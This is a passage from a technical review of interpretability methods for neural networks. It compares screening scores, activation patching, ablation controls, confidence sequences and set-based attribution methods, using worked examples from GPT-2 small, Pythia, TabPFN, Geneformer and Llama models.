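To test the scores, they subtracted a component's output from the input to either later heads or later MLPs and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. They did this for 156 components in Pythia-6.9B. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the rise in perplexity averaged 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. Across five Pythia models, these averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

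This is good evidence that the scores separate strong influences from weak ones, but the test was favourable to them. The researchers chose five components per layer, spread across the range of scores, and widely spaced items are easier to rank. With five items, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The ablation also removed exactly the signal the score measures, and perplexity on general text doesn't show which components matter for a particular task.

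On IOI, Chen, Plaat and van Stein traced credit backwards from chosen heads in GPT-2 small. Layer-0 heads received a large share of the credit whether or not a name was repeated. Comparing the two kinds of prompt helped pick out heads that respond to the repetition. Among heads feeding the S-inhibition heads, the share of duplicate-token head 3.0 fell from 4.39% to 0.21% when no name was repeated, and that of induction head 5.5 fell from 3.01% to 0.25%. But the share of head 0.1, which Wang and colleagues also list as a duplicate-token head, rose from 10.82% to 14.65%, so keeping only heads whose share falls would exclude it.

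### Equally selective heads in TabPFN

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, found a case where attention patterns did not predict ablation effects. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, and each of its 18 layers has three heads that attend across the table's columns. They measured how selective each head was by its normalised entropy, which is near 0 for a head that concentrates its attention and near 1 for one that spreads it evenly.

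On a dataset that used the formula y = a × b + c, Heads 0 and 2 in the first layer both had an entropy of about 0.22. Ablating Head 2 changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, the largest effect of any head in any layer, while ablating Head 0 had almost no effect. The same contrast appeared in the first layer on a second dataset, which had 50 input features.

Selective attention was therefore not enough to make a head necessary. It still gave some indication of a head's importance, since Head 2 was most selective in layer 6, where patching it also had its largest effect on the first dataset. Gupta and colleagues ablated heads one at a time on two synthetic datasets, so Head 0 could still contribute something that another component replaces when Head 0 is ablated.

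### Components that respond to the same input

Correlational scores are also vulnerable to confounding, in which two things vary together because they share a cause. Suppose two neurons both equal 1 when a name is repeated and 0 otherwise. When active, the first adds 3 to the logit difference, while no later component uses the second. The neurons have the same activation difference, a probe on either detects repetition perfectly, and both correlate perfectly with the output. But ablating the first when a name is repeated lowers the logit difference by 3, while ablating the second changes nothing.

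More prompts would separate the two neurons only if they responded differently to some. A gradient score separates them, giving 3 for one and 0 for the other, because it depends on the connections from each neuron to the output. Gradients therefore solve this form of confounding, but not the redundancy in the OR circuit.

### When no single ranking is possible

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on rankings of correlated input features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit model. They consider many models trained on the same kind of data with different random seeds, each of which assigns every feature an importance score. They want a ranking to be:

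- faithful, so that it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do;
- stable, so that the same ranking applies to every trained model;
- complete, so that it orders every pair of features.

Suppose one model scores income higher and another scores debt ratio higher. A complete ranking must put one of these features first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for the second model too, so it isn't faithful to that model. A ranking therefore can't be complete, stable and faithful at once.

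The proof requires only that such a reversal exists. Caraker and colleagues argue that correlation makes reversals inevitable in standard training, because a training method that treats two equivalent features alike will favour each half the time. They acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

The theorem doesn't rule out ranking the heads of GPT-2 small. Patching studies usually examine one trained model, and the paper lists a training process that yields only one model as one of its exceptions. If the prompts and the ablation method are also fixed, sorting heads by score meets all three conditions, except when scores tie exactly.

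The core of the proof still applies when something other than the model varies. Noising ranks S-inhibition head 8.6 above name mover 9.9, and denoising reverses that order, so no single ranking can be faithful to both. The same holds for any two prompt sets or ablation methods that rank a pair of components in opposite orders. The components don't need to be correlated, and a researcher can check for reversals directly.

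The symmetry argument applies only partly to attention heads. Swapping all the weights of two heads in the same layer leaves the model's function unchanged, so head numbers have no fixed meaning across retrained models, and a researcher would have to match heads by what they do before comparing them. Heads in different layers are not interchangeable, because the earlier one can influence the later one but not the reverse. That influence may make their activations correlated, whereas the theorem treats correlated features as equivalent.

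Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness when scoring input features. They average the scores over 25 or more models and report a tie when the average doesn't separate two features. A researcher could likewise average component scores over several prompt sets and leave some components tied. But the researcher could not tell from a tie whether the components replace each other, depend on each other or merely respond to the same input.

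## Checking a shortlist with targeted interventions

A tie or a high rank in a screening score is a reason to examine a component more closely, which requires an intervention. Patching only the high-scoring components saves most of the computation but may leave the rejected components untested.

### The procedure

The table sets out a full version of the procedure, with an explanation that each step can rule out and one that it can't.

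| Step | Can rule out | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score every component and keep the highest-scoring ones | Nothing yet | Important components with low scores |
| 2. Patch each shortlisted component exactly | Scores that don't reflect a causal effect | Components that matter only in combination |
| 3. Patch the whole shortlist together | A shortlist with no joint effect | Further contributions from outside it |
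| 4. Patch everything outside the shortlist together | A large outside contribution while the shortlist is intact | Backups, and effects that cancel |
| 5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on new prompts | Components that scored well by chance | Quirks that all the prompts share |
| 6. Patch random sets of the same size from the same layers | Damage that any similar set would cause | Damage that extends to other tasks |

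Step 3 should include the shortlisted components that had no effect alone. If two of them back each other up perfectly, neither will show an effect in step 2, and a researcher who drops them then will miss their joint effect.

### Twenty causes among 10,000 candidates

Suppose a network has 10,000 candidate components and 20 of them matter. Patching every candidate on 100 prompts takes 1,000,000 runs, while patching a shortlist of 200 takes 20,000. A gradient screen adds the equivalent of about 400 runs. Repeating the exact patches on 100 new prompts and patching 100 random control sets brings the total to about 50,000, which is 5% of the exhaustive search.

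Testing only the shortlist also produces fewer false positives. At a threshold of three standard errors, chance alone would produce about 27 among the 10,000 candidates but only about 0.5 among the 200 on the shortlist, provided the screen used different prompts from the test.

If the screen catches 80% of the important components, 16 of the 200 shortlisted components matter. Important components then make up 8% of the shortlist, compared with 0.2% of all candidates, so the screen has worked well. But the other four are among the 9,800 rejected candidates, and no further test of the shortlist will find them.

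The researcher could audit the rejects by patching a random sample of them. Suppose the sample contains 300 rejects and none has an effect. Since 0.99^300 is about 0.05, the researcher can be 95% confident only that at most about 1% of the rejects matter. One per cent of 9,800 is 98 components, nearly five times the 20 that matter in total. The audit would also take 30,000 runs, more than testing the shortlist took, and would have only a 12% chance of including any of the four missing components. For a 95% chance, the researcher would have to test about 5,200 rejects.

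### Patching all the rejects at once

Joint patching is much better at detecting that components are missing from the shortlist. Suppose each of the 20 components lowers the logit difference by 0.2 when patched, and their effects add up. Patching the shortlist then lowers it by 3.2, patching all 9,800 rejects lowers it by 0.8, and patching everything lowers it by 4.0. The researcher learns from 100 runs that a fifth of the effect lies outside the shortlist. The researcher could then find the four missing components by repeatedly splitting the rejects in half and patching each half that might contain one. This would take about 100 group patches, or 10,000 runs.

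This works because the components in the example don't interact. If a shortlisted component and its perfect backup among the rejects form an OR circuit, and no other component matters, patching the shortlist alone or the rejects alone has no effect, and only patching both groups together removes the behaviour.

Self-repair in real models is less complete, but it can still make the rejected components look unimportant. If a screen for the IOI task had kept the name movers and rejected their eight backups, step 4 would have shown less than a third of the contribution that Gong and colleagues found the backups can make.

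The researcher should therefore compare two effects of patching the rejects:

Effect with the shortlist intact = E(rejects)

Effect with the shortlist patched = E(everything) − E(shortlist)

The difference between the two effects is the cross-interaction between the two groups. A large difference suggests that the background changes what the rejected components do. For the heads outside the IOI circuit, the two effects even have opposite signs. But a small difference doesn't prove that the groups are independent, because the effects of backups and counterweights can cancel in the total.

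Patching thousands of components also puts the model in an unusual state, so a large effect may partly reflect general damage. A useful comparison is to patch everything outside a random set of 200 components. That set would contain only 0.4 of the 20 important components on average, so this should do much more damage than patching everything outside the real shortlist.

### Selection bias and matched controls

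Choosing the highest of many noisy estimates selects for luck as well as importance. Suppose none of the 10,000 candidates has any effect, and a researcher estimates each one's effect on 100 prompts with a standard error of 0.04. The 200 highest estimates would average about 0.10, half the effect of a real component in the example above. Estimates for the same 200 components on new prompts would average about zero.

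The new prompts protect against this only if researchers did not use them to choose the components, the shortlist's length or the output measure. They also usually share the original prompts' templates, so a component that responds to the template rather than the task can pass the held-out test.

Removing almost any group of components does some damage, and random control sets help measure how much to expect. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects attempts to hijack a language model with malicious instructions. They scored its heads in three ways and removed six high-scoring heads at a time. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by 0.007 to 0.015 from about 0.91. They suspect that other heads compensated. But without the corresponding fall for six random heads, we can't tell whether the chosen heads matter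 more than others.

The controls should match the shortlist in number, type and layer, since intervening on components in some layers does more damage than in others. If an important component can appear in its own control set, the comparison will understate the difference between the shortlist and the controls.

### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2

The intervention itself can be wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes an error in an existing program for ablating single heads in GPT-2 small. Each attention layer in this model joins the 64-number outputs of its 12 heads and multiplies the result by a matrix that mixes them into 768 new numbers. The program zeroed 64 numbers after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution rather than all of one head's.

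Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the matrix turns them into their sum and difference, (4, 2). Removing the first head before the mixing gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after the mixing gives (0, 2), and the 2 still depends on the first head.

Huang compared the faulty and correct methods on a copying task, in which four random words appear, the first three repeat, and the model should supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The result was similar in DistilGPT2, a smaller model. A short test can catch this error by checking that an ablation changes only the chosen head's 64 numbers. Huang runs such a test before every experiment.

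The audit also shows that accuracy can miss the effect of ablating a head. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so most drops in confidence would leave its accuracy unchanged. Its average log-probability for the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.44. Ablating a head could lower this to 0.29 and still leave the right word as the most likely one. On a second task, simple addition, accuracy was 0% before any ablation, so it could not fall. Huang therefore used log-probability throughout.

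Huang chose five heads on half of the 200 copying prompts and tested them on the other half.

| Heads | Average fall in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the chosen heads. The two halves of the prompts also gave nearly the same ranking of all 144 heads (rank correlation 0.974), so chance selection can't explain the result.

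It is much less clear that these heads are specific to copying. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of the right answer to the addition problems by about 0.27. The gap of 0.139 between the two tasks was larger than for most random sets of heads, but a gap that large would occur by chance in 7.8% of comparisons. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, the gap shrank to 0.056, and the share of comparisons that would match it by chance rose to 27.4%. The heads chosen in DistilGPT2 did pass the same test, with a gap of 0.492.

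Huang ablated five heads (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) one at a time and averaged the effects, so the audit can't detect redundancy. None is an induction head in the IOI circuit, although copying a repeated sequence is what induction heads do. The induction heads may compensate for one another when only one is removed, or zeroing heads in the first layer may do more general damage. A joint ablation of the known induction heads would help distinguish these explanations.

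### Ablating more and more of a ranking

A researcher can vary the length of the shortlist by ablating the top 5 components, then the top 10, and so on. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) used this design in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* to study everyday reasoning in 15 language models. In one of their prompts, a painting is north of a man named Ali, he turns around, and the question is where the painting is now.

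Studdiford and Lupyan scored each head by comparing two patches, one from a prompt with a different object, such as a statue, which doesn't affect the answer, and one from a prompt with a different direction, which does. A head is content-sensitive if the irrelevant change affects its contribution more, and abstraction-sensitive if the relevant change does. To save compute, they estimated the patches from the heads' direct contributions to the logits. They report that these estimates agreed closely with single-head ablations on their prompts.

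They then zeroed the top-ranked heads at every token position, in sets of up to half of all heads, and compared each set with five random sets of the same size. Averaged across the models, ablating content-sensitive heads reduced the correlation between the models' logit differences and human accuracy by 0.124 more than ablating random heads did, and reduced the average logit difference by 0.258 more. They chose the heads without using human answers, so the selection didn't cause the drop in correlation.

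The evidence is weaker for the largest sets and for individual models. Studdiford and Lupyan drew each random set from heads outside both the content-sensitive and the abstraction-sensitive sets. Because those two sets come from opposite ends of one ranking, too few heads remain for a random set of equal size once each covers more than a third of the model, and none remain once each covers half. In Gemma-4-12B, the published estimate for the logit difference has the opposite sign, which would mean that ablating content-sensitive heads did less damage than ablating random ones.

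They also found that the activity of the 11 most important heads in Gemma-2-27B helped predict which questions people got right, even after accounting for question type and word frequency. But in a control, random sets of heads from the same model predicted human accuracy about as well, so this information appears to be widespread in the model and not specific to those 11 heads.

### When random heads matter more than chosen ones

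*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applies the procedure to Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well their attention patterns matched a database of known gene regulation, then tested whether ablating the top heads would make the model's attention worse at predicting which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene. A score of 0.5 means the predictions are at chance, and 1 means they are perfect.

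| Heads zeroed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

Only the random heads caused a statistically significant fall. Kendiukhov concludes that the relevant computation is spread redundantly across the network, so the heads that resemble gene regulation aren't needed for it.

A simpler explanation may be that the ablation scores came from the attention patterns in layer 13, which no change in a later layer could affect. Kendiukhov reports a score of 0.704 for those patterns, the same as the baseline. This would explain why the score stayed at exactly 0.704 after zeroing all the heads in layer 14, and after zeroing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, since even layer 13's MLP acts after its attention. Random ablations would have been more likely to change the input to layer 13,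 because random heads come from the whole network, while the heads that best match known regulation tend to be in later layers.

Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the model's internal states, and found that ablating top-ranked heads changed the model's outputs 23 times as much as ablating random ones. But an intervention can change the output without affecting the layer being measured. Random heads drawn from the same layers as the top-ranked ones would be a better control. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study lacks a decisive positive control, meaning a known regulatory mechanism that the test should detect.

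The paper's case against using attention patterns to infer gene regulation doesn't depend on the ablations. Simple properties of each gene, such as how much its activity varies, predicted the responses with a score of 0.895, and adding the attention patterns lowered the score by 0.0004.

### Choosing tests as the results come in

Researchers often look at early results, test the promising components further and stop when the evidence seems clear. This makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval invalid. If a researcher checks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate rises from a nominal 5% to about 19%.

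Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts statistical methods that allow this way of working. The researcher first declares what to estimate, which is the average of a score Y between 0 and 1 over a distribution of prompts and a distribution Π of interventions. For patching, Y can be the share of the behaviour that a denoising patch restores. The method then produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with the following guarantee:

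P(the true average lies inside every interval, at every sample size) ≥ 95%

Because the guarantee covers all sample sizes together, the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among the sample sizes, with a smaller share for each later one. After n tests, the interval extends this far on each side of the observed average:

half-width = √(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

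At 2,000 tests, this gives a bound of 0.070. If the researcher had fixed the sample size in advance, the bound would be 0.030, so allowing early stopping more than doubles the width.

A second version is based on betting and needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little. For each candidate m for the true average, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. Each score Y multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λ(Y − m), where λ is the size of the bet, set before the score is known. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rejects every m for which the capital reaches 20.

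Suppose every score is 1 and the researcher wants to rule out an average of 0.9. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, λ = 0.5, each score multiplies the capital by 1.05, so the capital passes 20 after 62 tests. In Asiaee's experiments with an unaltered network, which scores perfectly by definition, the betting version needed 64 tests and the simpler version needed 889.

The researcher can also change which interventions to sample as results arrive. At each step, Asiaee mixes the declared distribution with any other distribution q̃ that the researcher prefers, and weights the resulting score to correct for the change:

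sampling distribution q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃

weight = Π(chosen intervention) / q(chosen intervention)

For example, suppose Π gives each of 200 shortlisted components a probability of 0.005, and α is 0.3. A researcher who suspects one component assigns it half of the probability in q̃. This raises its sampling probability to 0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.1535, so its results get a weight of 0.033. A component with zero probability under q̃ gets the maximum weight, 1.43. The weighted average still estimates the unweighted average over all 200 components, no matter how the researcher's suspicions change.

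The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The prompts must be independent draws from the declared distribution.
- The researcher must choose each sampling distribution before seeing the score it will produce.
- Every intervention in Π must keep some chance of selection.
- The score must have fixed limits.

To meet the last condition for patching, Asiaee sets negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. This clipping can make a patch with no average effect appear to have one. If a patch restores 10% of the behaviour on half the prompts and removes 10% on the other half, its true average effect is zero. After clipping, the average is 5%, and with enough runs the method would certify it as positive. Clipping to a wider range, such as −1 to 1, and then rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1 would avoid the problem in this case.

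The interval also applies to only one quantity, chosen in advance. To make separate claims about 200 components, the researcher has to divide the error allowance by 200, which raises the required capital from 20 to 4,000. In the example with perfect scores, this increases the number of tests per component from 62 to 170.

Adaptive sampling didn't reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's own comparison. Certifying that a compressed image classifier was at least 90% faithful took a median of 1,217 tests with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with a sampler that concentrated on past failures. Even showing that a classifier was unfaithful took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with the adaptive sampler. Each median comes from only five runs, but the method's main benefit seems to be keeping the interval valid when a researcher has other reasons to adapt the tests.

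On the IOI task, the betting version took 102 runs to certify that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour on average, and 110 runs to certify the same for the three name movers alone. The estimate is precise, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because denoising can miss the earlier heads that the name movers depend on.

The method can also audit rejected candidates, scoring each as 1 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't. If every score is 0, ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 600 candidates with Asiaee's limit on bets, compared with 300 for a sample fixed in advance. The audit would still most likely not find the four missing components in the example.

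### Which mechanisms suit a shortlist

Screening and patching work best when a few components produce most of the effect and each leaves a trace that the screen can detect. Exact patches then remove false positives from the shortlist, and joint patches show whether it misses much of the effect. A researcher who finds that 16 components account for 80% of an effect can reasonably claim that those 16 matter, even without identifying the other four.

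Dormant backups don't meet the second condition, and the screen can miss a perfect one no matter how many prompts it uses. The joint patches may show that the behaviour survives without the shortlist, but not which components preserve it. Finding those components requires a conditional search, which screens the model again after removing the main components.

Behaviours made up of many tiny effects don't meet the first condition. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 candidates each contribute 0.001 to a total effect of 2 logits. Even a perfect screen could put only 200 of them on the shortlist, which would together account for 0.2 logits. If each effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of just 0.05, confirming a single component at three standard errors would take 22,500 prompts, or 4.5 million runs for the whole shortlist. Patching all the rejected candidates together would show within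 a few hundred runs that 90% of the effect lies outside the shortlist, but no other short list could account for most of it either.

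## Scoring sets of components

Several methods score components by what they do in combination. One is conditional search, which measures components while certain others are missing. None of these methods can test every combination, so they differ mainly in which ones they test.

### Averaging over random sets

The simplest choice is a random one. Put the components in a random order, patch them one after another, and record how much the logit difference falls as each joins the patched set. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In the notation for joint effects:

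Shapley value of A = average over all orders of [E(A and everything before it) − E(everything before it)]

= E(A) + sum of xINT(T) / |T| over every set T that contains A and at least one other component

A component's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the components could be patched. This average splits each interaction equally among the components involved, and the values of all components add up to the effect of patching them all together. Gong and colleagues cite Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that applies Shapley values to neurons.

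Shapley values can detect components that single patches miss. In the threshold example, 20 of 144 heads do the same job, and the behaviour fails once six of them are patched. Patching any one head has no effect, but each of the 20 has a Shapley value of 0.05, because it has a one in 20 chance of being the sixth of them to be patched when heads are patched in random order. Estimating that value to within a third of its size takes about 170 random orders. At 144 runs per order, that is about 25,000 runs, compared with 144 for patching each head once.

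Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, describe a related scheme that uses every run to score every component. They patch random sets of equal size, and a component's score is the average effect of the sets that include it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. An irrelevant component can score slightly below zero, because the sets that include it have one fewer place for components that matter. They used this scheme only on smaller models because of the compute it requires.

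A single average also hides how components interact. With two components, a component's Shapley value is the average of its noising and denoising effects, so it is 0.5 in both the OR and the AND circuit.

Opposite effects can also cancel in a Shapley value. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lower the logit difference by 1.44 when patched before the circuit and raise it by 1.08 when patched after it. Treating the circuit and the other heads as two components gives the other heads a Shapley value of only 0.18. A researcher who saw only that value would conclude that these heads barely matter.

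### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues measure each component against one chosen background instead of averaging over many. The researcher supplies a set S of components already known to matter, such as the three name movers. Conditional co-ablation then ranks the remaining components by how much their ablation effects grow once S is gone:

Score(u) = size(logit change from removing u after S) − size(logit change from removing u alone)

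size(v) = average over prompts of Σ p × (v − v̄)²

Here v is the change in a token's logit, p is the probability the intact model gives that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by p. This is a variance, so adding the same amount to every logit counts as zero. It should count as zero because such a shift leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

The method needs two runs per candidate and two shared runs, so 141 candidate heads take 284 runs per prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring all 1,024 heads on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

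The cost stays linear because the method measures the sum of the interactions without separating them. In terms of joint effects:

E(S and u) − E(S) − E(u) = sum of xINT(R and u) over every non-empty subset R of S

With three name movers, the right-hand side has seven terms for each candidate: three pairs, three trios and one set of four. The left-hand side gives their total directly. Measuring only the three pairs would take about twice as many runs, but it recovered the backups almost as well as the total did, which suggests that most of the interaction in this circuit is pairwise.

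The identity is exact for the change in each logit, but the score then compares the sizes of effects and ignores their direction. For example, patching the name movers changes the average noising effect of backup head 11.2 from −0.36 to +0.24. Squaring these averages gives 0.13 and 0.06, so a score based on the squares would fall even though the head has started to help.

The table shows how well various rankings recovered the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

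| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Best attribution score from the intact model (AtP\* with GradDrop) | 0.665 |
| Conditional co-ablation with 16 matched wrong sets in place of the name movers | 0.40 |
| Growth in attribution patching scores after removing the name movers | 0.911 |
| Co-activation with the name movers, without ablation | 0.93 |

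Each wrong set contained three heads and matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. Their failure shows that the ranking depends on which heads are missing, not on how badly the model is damaged.

The last two rows weaken the case for this method. Running attribution patching before and after the removal recovers most of the signal in a few passes. Co-activation, which finds heads whose output sizes vary with those of the name movers, does almost as well without removing anything.

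Gong and colleagues therefore tested whether the top eight heads produce the repair. After they removed the name movers, holding these heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. Adding the eight heads to an incomplete circuit also reduced the gap between its response to losing the name movers and the full model's from 0.47 to 0.24, while with random heads it was 0.50. Heads chosen only by their effect after removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but holding them fixed lowered the logit difference by only 0.03, so they don't seem to produce the repair.

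Another test removed the name movers together with either the selected heads or the documented backups. The resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart. Random heads came almost as close, at 1.24, so this is weak evidence that the selected heads play the backups' role. Comparing whole output distributions supported the method more clearly, with a divergence of 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random heads.

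The main practical limit is the need for a known starting set. Adding one unrelated head to the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A researcher who chose the starting set by noising could easily leave out name mover 9.6, because noising ranks it 142nd of 144 heads. Denoising would be a better first step here, since it ranks 9.9 and 9.6 first and second.

It is also unclear how well the method works on other mechanisms. The scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

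### Gates without a starting set

Chen and colleagues' 2025 method needs no starting set. It labels connections as AND, OR or additive by comparing a noising search with a denoising search. An OR label means that the connection may have a substitute, which a researcher could not learn from a Shapley value or a single noising score.

This method is limited to a fixed list of possible interactions. In the threshold example, removing one head from the intact model has no effect, and neither does restoring one head in the corrupted model, so single patches in either direction would leave all 20 heads unlabeled. The labels also describe how connections combine at the component that receives them, so they don't rank components across the whole model.

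### Re-estimating effects as the set changes

Conditional co-ablation measures effects again after one removal. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) repeat the measurement many times as they build a set of components. They aim to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without instructions or examples, by adding a fixed amount to the outputs of a few neurons in the attention heads.

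The method first measures how each neuron's average activation differs between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. Multiplying this difference by a modified gradient gives an estimate of the effect of adding the difference to the neuron's activation. The neurons with the largest estimates form the initial set. An optimiser then recomputes the gradients with the current changes in place and adjusts the choice of neurons and the strength of each change. It takes up to 50 steps and starts again from ten different points.

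A small example shows why recomputing the gradient after a change helps. Suppose a network copies its input x into two values and multiplies them, so the output is x². With x = 1, adding 1 to the input raises the output by 3, and adding 1 to one of the copies raises it by 1. Making both changes raises it by 5, which is 1 more than the sum of their separate effects because the changes interact. The gradient estimate for changing the input is 2 at the original point and 3 after the change to the copy, so the recomputed estimate includes the interaction.

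With 64 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, the method averaged 89% accuracy on six tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. The initial set alone reached 66%, and the unaltered model reached 2%. The gap between the refined and initial sets shrank when they contained as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, with the refined set reaching 90% and the initial set 84%.

Some of this gain comes from adjusting each neuron's strength separately, rather than from choosing a better combination. The refined set allowed this, while the initial set used a single scaling factor for all its neurons. Ernst and colleagues test only whether the neurons can induce a task. A set that succeeds may not be the one the model uses when it reads ten examples, and removing it might not stop the model from doing the task.

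### Matryoshka attribution

Arora and colleagues learn a ranking by gradient descent. Matryoshka attribution gives each component a trainable score and looks for scores whose top components preserve the behaviour at every circuit size. The circuits fit inside one another like Russian dolls. Each training step works as follows:

1. choose a circuit size k at random;
2. convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k;
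3. run the clean prompt, mixing each component's output with its corrupted value;
4. adjust the scores to reduce the loss, for example by raising the logit difference.

weight = σ(score + c), with c chosen so that the weights add up to k

mixed output = weight × recomputed output + (1 − weight) × corrupted value

objective: minimise the average loss over all values of k and all prompt pairs

The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. Every weight rises with k, so a component that belongs to a small circuit also belongs to every larger one.

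After one training step, the scores match, on average, a version of the integrated gradients used in EAP-IG. Further steps can account for interactions between components, because each gradient depends on which other components the current scores keep. But training partially mixes original and replacement activations, which creates activations that no prompt produces. Evaluation avoids this mixing by keeping or replacing each component completely.

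The objective treats OR and AND circuits differently. With two components and k = 1, let their weights be w and 1 − w. The smooth OR circuit outputs 1 − w(1 − w), which is highest when one component has all the weight. The AND circuit outputs w(1 − w), which is highest when the weights are equal. Training will therefore tend to raise the weight of one OR component and lower the weight of its substitute. This is right for finding a small working circuit, but the substitute can rank next to components that do nothing.

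Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka attribution on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which ranks circuit discovery methods on 12 combinations of model and task. The benchmark rescales faithfulness so that 0 matches a model with everything patched and 1 matches the intact model. Its main score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the components to all of them. Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

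Circuits that matched the intact model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits produce a far larger logit difference than the model does. In IOI, for example, a ranking can produce circuits that exceed the model's logit difference by leaving out the negative name movers. This counts as success if the researcher wants the components that best support the right answer, but not if they want those that reproduce the model's behaviour.

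Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the score. Because faithfulness has no upper limit, a very high value at one circuit size can make up for failures at others. Large circuits also dominate the area. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because its faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the components to all of them.

They therefore add a measure called compactness, which counts how often the right answer beats the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution scores either higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the type of component. Training more often on small circuits puts it ahead but lowers its CPR somewhat.

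### JuntaLearner

JuntaLearner, the method in *Slaying the Hydra*, trains in the opposite direction. It patches the selected components and looks for sets that do the most damage when patched. For an OR circuit, it has to find both components, because patching only one has no effect.

The method gives every candidate a trainable number that controls how often it is selected. Training then repeats these steps:

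1. add random noise to each candidate's number and select the k highest, several times over, to get several sets;
2. patch each set on the same prompt pairs and measure the fall in the logit difference;
3. adjust the numbers so that more damaging sets become more likely;
4. reduce k once the leading candidates have settled, or when the steps for that size run out.

The default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 heads for GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Large sets are more likely to include components that matter only together. In the threshold example, about 4% of random sets of 20 heads break the behaviour, compared with one in 287,000 sets of six. Smaller sets then help separate the members of a damaging set.

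Vaidyanathan and colleagues compute the final ranking by adding up each candidate's gradients over all of training. They rescale the gradients at each step and cap unusually large values so that one lucky draw can't determine a candidate's rank. They don't use the numbers at the end of training because the optimiser adapts its step size to each candidate, which hides the difference between a strong effect and a weak but consistent one.

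They describe the method as avoiding first-order approximations, which is true of how it measures damage, since each set gets an exact patch. But the updates in step 3 still depend on gradients, so a smooth approximation replaces the all-or-nothing choice of components. A perfectly sharp threshold has a gradient of zero on both sides, so it couldn't guide the updates.

### Pinning downstream components

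JuntaLearner can also stop later components from compensating by selecting some of the candidates downstream of the patched set and holding them at their clean values. The paper calls these components witnesses, a term from the theory of actual causation. In the rock-throwing example, the witness is the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

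Effect of M with witnesses W = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with M corrupted and W held at its clean values)

Because a researcher rarely knows which components to pin, the method averages this effect over random choices of M and W. In IOI, the name movers had a smaller effect than their backups without pinning (0.14 versus 0.74) and a larger one with it (1.16 versus 0.60).

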